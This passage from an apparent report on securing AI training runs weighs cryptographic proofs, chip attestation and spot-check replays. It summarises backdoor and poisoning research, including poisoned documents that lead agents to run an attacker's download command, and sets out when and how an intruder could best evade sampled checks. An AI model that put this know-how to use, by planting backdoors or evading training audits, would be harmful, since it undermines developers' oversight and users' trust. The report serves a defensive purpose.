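The storage figure also looks low. Keeping the weights for the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-weight model takes 81 terabytes, but proving a full step also requires the optimizer state. At 5.29 terabytes per full checkpoint, 100 steps would take about 530 terabytes. A large cluster could store that, but checking an arbitrary step once the run is over would require keeping every checkpoint or replaying from older ones. The proposal also lets the auditor check each stretch of the run before the trainer deletes the data.

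The proofs themselves add about $326,000, or 0.33% of the run's cost. That pays for 10,000 single-operation checks, 600 checks of one to six layers, and only ten proofs of a complete step. Proving a complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, nearly 300 times the roughly 26 GPU-hours needed to replay an average training step of Llama 3.1's largest version. The true ratio may be higher, because the proof estimate covers a batch of 2,048 word fragments, while an average step of that run processed more than 12 million.

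The method hides the recomputation, but the trainer still reruns every step that the auditor selects, so the limits of sampling still apply. If the auditor samples ten complete steps out of 100,000, the chance of catching a single bad step is about 0.01%. The 10,000 smaller checks add little if an intruder trains on one undeclared batch, because every later operation in that step would be consistent with the batch and only the check of the input would fail. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps would almost certainly include one, but the researchers estimate that this many checks would cost up to $14 million, or 14% of the run's cost.

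#### Three years to a prototype

The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the stage that computes the gradients, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done. Their first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1's largest version. If proving the backward pass turns out to have a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the protocol.

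The design covers only the main training stage of ordinary dense models. It excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the reinforcement learning that many developers use to teach models to reason, and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these later without starting again, but they have only outlined how.

### Signatures from the chip

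Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip loaded that exact program.

Attested hardware removes the need to rerun any of the training, and Xia and colleagues describe it as fast compared with cryptographic proofs. However, a valid signature does not show that the program is harmless, and it covers the training data only if the program hashes the data it reads and the chip signs that hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* argues that attestation alone cannot settle disputes about which data a trainer used.

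The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness for international agreements, because only a handful of companies make suitable chips and a rival state would have to rely on them. They also propose a cheaper version of the tap that runs on the trainer's own network cards with attested firmware, but accept that it is weaker against well-resourced attackers.

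A more immediate problem is that the trainer owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server processor and its DDR5 memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines and showed that such keys could undermine the attestation of AI jobs on Nvidia GPUs. At about the same time, another group published Battering RAM, which attacks older DDR4 memory with a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protections, but a verifier checking a dishonest trainer has to worry about them most.

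Shavit expected that determined trainers could defeat attestation, but relied on inspectors to notice afterwards, because most physical attacks damage the chip. A device in a memory slot can work without damaging anything, and the trainer can remove it before the inspectors arrive. GPU memory is harder to reach this way because it sits in the same package as the processor. Attestation would be safer in a facility like the one Shavit proposed, where neither side could work on the machines unobserved.

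## Could spot checks replace parallel builds?

A developer protecting its own training run from an intruder could train the model twice, following the example of SolarWinds' parallel builds, or recompute a sample of segments in a second environment. Neither approach requires zero-knowledge proofs or a neutral facility.

| | Parallel build | Spot check of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainer compares | The finished programs | The end of each replayed segment |
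| Share of the work covered | All of it | Only the replayed segments, perhaps 1% |
| What counts as agreement | Identical hashes | Identical hashes if training is bit-exact, otherwise a distance within the tolerance |
| What an intruder must control to pass | Both environments, or the comparison | The training environment, plus either luck in the draw or the replay environment as well |

The first row matters most. If two complete builds produce the same hash, any tampering in one environment either happened in the other too or had no effect on the product. Replaying a segment shows only that its end follows from its beginning. That beginning came from the training environment, so trusting it requires trusting the segment before it, and so on back to the starting weights. One false segment that nobody replays is enough to make everything after it untrustworthy.

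Full duplication is not the norm in software either. SLSA, a set of security standards for software builds, relies on *provenance*, a record of who built a program, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* says that the standard does not require reproducible builds, and that developing several independent in-house rebuilders for closed-source software is "likely prohibitively expensive". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes another difficulty that arises in training. A developer can check a finished model against a reference hash, but the weights change at every training step, so there is no stable hash to check against during training. Replay avoids this problem by computing a new reference for the segments it covers.

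### What each check would show

The table covers an intruder's actions over the course of a run. In the last column, the trainer builds its training software in several environments and compares the hashes, but trains the model only once. "Match" means the check finds nothing wrong. The table assumes bit-exact training except in the row on small changes.

| What the intruder changes | Spot check | Full rerun | Parallel build of the training software |
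|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the dataset, before the commitment | Match | Match | Match |
| Source code that every environment uses | Match | Match | Match |
| The compiled training program, in one environment | Mismatch if the trainer draws a segment where it acted | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The data or gradients in one segment | Mismatch if the trainer draws it | Mismatch | Match |
| The weights, by less than the tolerance in each segment | Match, unless training is bit-exact | Mismatch only if training is bit-exact | Match |
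| A stored checkpoint | Mismatch in the chain of hashes | Mismatch | Match |
| The finished file | Mismatch with the last hash in the chain | Mismatch | Match |

The first two rows list attacks on the inputs, which a replay reproduces. In the remaining rows, the attack is on the computation, and the machines did something other than what the log records.

### Poison that replays perfectly

An attacker can poison a developer's training data without breaking into its network, because much of that data comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each document contained ordinary text,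 then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal for an attacker, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

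*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that would be more useful to an attacker, and did include later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments), of which 0.1% were poison. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and mentioned that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The researchers then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer.

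The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained such a path. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests. The poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

This took far more than 250 poisoned documents, since the 0.1% came to about half a million. In a single run with only 2,500, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. That run used a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, which was much weaker and reached only 20% in a comparable run with the full 0.1%. There is therefore strong evidence that a few hundred documents are enough to teach simple behaviours, but little evidence that they are enough for the behaviours an attacker would most want. The attack did succeed more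 often on larger models, rising from 13.1% for the smallest to 92.7% for the largest, which is a bad sign for frontier models.

An attacker may be able to plant even the larger dose. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker could get the equivalent of 250 documents through by planting about 290 million tokens. That would be only 0.0003% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

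#### Committing to the data earlier

Whether a poisoned document counts as an input depends on when the trainer commits to the data. Suppose an intruder adds the document while the trainer is cleaning the raw text. If the trainer commits only to the finished dataset, the document is part of the declared inputs and every replay will match. If the trainer commits to the raw archive and the cleaning code, and prepares the dataset in two environments, the two datasets will have different hashes.

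The same comparison would catch an intruder who replaced the filtering program with a weaker one in only one environment. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad samples to see whether the filter still removes them, which could work even if both environments run the weakened filter. Neither method detects poisoned data that is already in the raw archive and can pass an unaltered filter.

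### Malicious training code

Training code is an input too. An intruder might change the trainer's repository, or an open-source library that all its machines install, to add a small extra gradient at certain steps. Every environment would then run the same altered program and get the same result, so comparing results would not reveal the change. This would be the training equivalent of the XZ backdoor, and the main defence is still human code review. If the intruder alters the compiled program in only one environment, a parallel build of the software exposes the change before training starts, at a tiny fraction of the run's cost.

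Malicious code can't escape a replay by behaving well when it is observed. Sunburst shut down on machines that looked like a test lab, which helps against tests for malicious behaviour, but a replay compares the results of two runs. If the code runs its malicious behaviour on a training cluster of 16,000 GPUs and hides it on a replay cluster of 512, the results differ in every segment where it acted.

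To look for shared malicious code, the trainer could replay a few segments with a separately written training program. The two programs would round differently, so the comparison would need a tolerance, and a weak enough hidden term would still pass. But if the term acts at every step, every segment will contain it, so one or two replays would be enough to look for it. Writing a second program that can run a frontier model's training steps is a lot of work.

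### One altered segment

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes an insider who hacks the training system to insert untracked data. Unlike poison in the declared dataset, this attack changes the computation, so replaying an altered segment with its declared batches gives a different result. The chance that spot checks catch it depends on how many segments the insider has to alter.

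A second experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that one segment could be enough. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training, and mixed in poisoned text for between 100 and 300 steps. The model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the cases they followed up, it did so almost every time, and it still wrote English without the trigger or after a similar-looking phrase. A hundred steps fit into one 120-step segment. In a run with 10,000 such segments, a trainer who replays 100 at random has a 1% chance of catching the change.

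The much larger dose that Hu and colleagues used, 100 million tokens, might also fit into one segment, since 120 average steps of Llama 3.1's largest version process about 1.5 billion. But they scattered the poison over the whole run, so their results don't show whether it would work if concentrated in one segment. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned documents when these were packed into a few batches. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text.

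Scattering the poison makes it easier for a random check to find. If an intruder adds 250 undeclared documents at random points, they will land in about 247 of the 10,000 segments, and 100 random replays have a 92% chance of including at least one of those segments. This only helps if the replay is precise enough to detect the change. At the document length Souly and colleagues used, each document would be about one part in 7,000 of an average Llama 3.1 batch, and in the data-forging tests 16-bit rounding errors could hide much larger replacements. Bit-exact training makes scattering risky for the intruder and also prevents them from hiding weight changes smaller than the tolerance. It can't expose a change confined to one segment that nobody replays.

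A concentrated change also has to last until the end of training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three cases and don't claim a general rule. A backdoor planted early in a run of 1.2 million steps would have to survive hundreds of times as much clean training, so an intruder has good reason to act near the end of the run or during fine-tuning. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

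### Editing the weights directly

An intruder can also change the weights without using any data. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude changes easy to detect, because zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged checkpoints.

Targeted edits are less obvious. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts in a language model by altering one matrix W in one layer to

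W′ = W + u·vᵀ,

where v responds to a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and u carries the new association, such as Rome. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used this method on GPT-J, an open model, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to a public site under a name one letter away from the original developer's, to show how easily people could download a tampered model. Planting one false fact is much simpler than planting a hidden behaviour, but the edit takes very little computation and barely affects the rest of the model.

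What a check shows depends on when the edit happens. If the intruder edits a stored checkpoint while training is paused, the file no longer matches the hash that the trainer recorded when saving it, so a chain of hashes exposes the edit without any replay. Such pauses are common because a cluster normally has to reload a saved state after every interruption. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an Open Source Security Foundation interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, mentions interns who compromised a checkpoint of another intern's training job, so that the job restarted from bad weights. He gives no details.

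If the intruder edits the weights in memory before the trainer hashes them, the hash chain stays intact, and only replaying that segment reveals the edit.

### Swapping the finished file

Swapping the finished model is the closest equivalent to what Sunspot did. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned version of a model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying where each came from at every stage.

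Developers already have a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes, which can include hashes of the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. According to the OpenSSF interview, Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, signs models on upload and verifies the signatures.

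A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, which is why the infected Orion file had a valid one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends a second signed statement at publication.

The coalition distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a certain hash, from a provenance claim, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs. Both claims are only as reliable as their signer. If the machine that trains the model also writes the provenance record, an intruder who controls the machine can make it sign a false one. SLSA's higher levels add protection against tampering with the build and the record. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates provenance records for models on GitHub's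 and Google's cloud services. It cites the SolarWinds attack as the kind of threat SLSA addresses. In *Building Trust in AI*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs describe prototypes that combine data checks with records of a model's history across the whole pipeline. Spot checks can supplement these records by testing whether the training they describe produced the weights.

The released file is also rarely identical to the last checkpoint. Developers remove the optimizer state, change the file format and often *quantize* the weights (store them with fewer digits). Each step changes the hash, so the chain breaks just before release, when an intruder could most easily swap the file. OpenSSF is working on a format that would let a developer attest that one model is a quantized version of another. The trainer can test that claim by running the conversion in two environments and comparing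 the hashes, which takes very little computation compared with training.

The signature should cover more than the weights. Microsoft pointed out in February 2026 that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that attackers may tamper with either.

### The odds for an intruder

Spot checks work well against an intruder who has to interfere often, as Sunspot did when it attacked every Orion build it recognised. If a similar attack on training altered 10% of the segments, 100 random replays would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding a mismatch. The intruder has to make each change before the trainer draws the segments to replay, and any mismatch stops the release and starts an investigation that could end months of secret access. Rehearsals, such as the trial injection before Sunburst, add to the intruder's risk. An intruder who altered one segment in each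 of ten runs would have about a 10% chance of exposure.

Spot checks can't replace a second run when an attacker alters only one segment. One altered segment may be enough for the attack to succeed, and the chance of catching it is only the share of the run that the trainer replays. SolarWinds' comparison of parallel builds doesn't have this gap.

At the price used earlier, $2 per GPU-hour, repeating the training of Llama 3.1's largest version would cost about $62 million. A second run would raise the chance of detecting an intruder who alters one early segment from 1% to nearly 100%. It would not help against someone who posts poisoned documents on the web, which requires no break-in. At present, most developers would probably gain more protection by spending the money on checking their data and code.

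There are reasons to doubt this. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning the public web as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control which documents survive filtering or how they affect the model. An intruder inside the pipeline, however, can choose what data the model trains on and when. If developers get much better at filtering, altering a single segment could become the easier attack, and the second run would be more useful.

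### A mixed design

The trainer can duplicate the stages that take little computation and sample the expensive one:

1. **Software.** Build the training, replay and conversion programs in two isolated environments, and compare the hashes before the run starts.
2. **Data.** Commit to the raw archive, prepare the dataset twice, and compare the results.
3. **Every training step.** Hash each batch as the machines load it and compare it with the committed order. Link the checkpoint hashes into a chain, so that each segment begins exactly where the last one ended.
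4. **Pretraining.** Replay the last segments every time and the others at random.
5. **Fine-tuning.** Replay short runs in full.
6. **Release.** Convert the final checkpoint in both environments, compare the files, and sign them only if they match.

Hashing every batch covers the whole run and forces an intruder to tamper after the data has been loaded, such as in the GPUs' memory. Recording more would soon become impractical. Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data for every step would create major storage bottlenecks.

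The replay rate should rise gradually towards the end of the run, so an intruder gains little by acting just before the last segments. The table shows this schedule for the 10,000 segments of the Llama 3.1 example. The last column gives the chance of catching a single altered segment, assuming bit-exact training.

| Part of the run | Segments | Expected replays | Chance of catching one altered segment |
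|---|---|---|---|
| First 90% | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Next 9% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Last 1% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

This makes 280 replays, or 2.8% of the run, which would cost about $1.7 million at the average cost of a segment. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because Meta used larger batches after the early part of training. Bit-exact training would add another $1 million to $5 million if the slowdown measured on eight GPUs held at this scale. The total would be roughly 4% to 11% of the cost of the run, not counting storage and replaying the fine-tuning stages.

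The design will also stop some honest releases. If faulty chips silently corrupted about nine segments in the run, as Meta's figures suggested, these 280 replays would include at least one corrupted segment about 22% of the time. To release weights untouched by the error, the trainer would have to redo all the training after that segment. This is another reason to replay each day's drawn segments promptly.

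Fine-tuning is harder to check when it includes long reinforcement learning runs. These can take too much computation to repeat in full, so the trainer would have to sample them as it does pretraining. The trainer should replay a larger share of these runs than of pretraining, because changes made this late have less time to fade.

#### Keeping the environments apart

None of this helps if the intruder also controls the replay environment, so that environment needs its own administrators, passwords, and copy of the committed data and code. It should receive the hashes from the training cluster before it draws segments, and the cluster should not be able to alter the environment's records.

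Separate passwords don't protect against someone with authority over both environments. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls and easily justify unusual access. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which deals with models that secretly serve one person or group, urges developers to apply zero-trust rules to the training pipeline, so that nobody, including executives, gets access because of their position alone. A mismatch should therefore block the release automatically, and no single person should be able to override the block.

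A bit-exact comparison would still require both environments to use the same type of GPU and the manufacturer's drivers and libraries. Malicious code in those drivers or libraries would produce the same wrong result in both environments, like Thompson's compiler. The trainer could replay a few segments on another manufacturer's chips and look for differences larger than a set tolerance.

#### If a backdoor turns up later

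The training log is still useful after release. Suppose someone discovers a backdoor trigger a year later, and the trainer has kept every tenth checkpoint, about 1,000 in all. The trainer can try the trigger on the middle checkpoint, then keep halving the range in which the backdoor first appeared. If the backdoor stayed in the model once it appeared, about ten tests narrow its origin to ten segments, which would cost about $60,000 to replay.

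If the replays match the log, the backdoor came from the declared data or code, and the trainer can search the batches in the replayed segments for the documents responsible. If a replay doesn't match, something changed the computation during the run.
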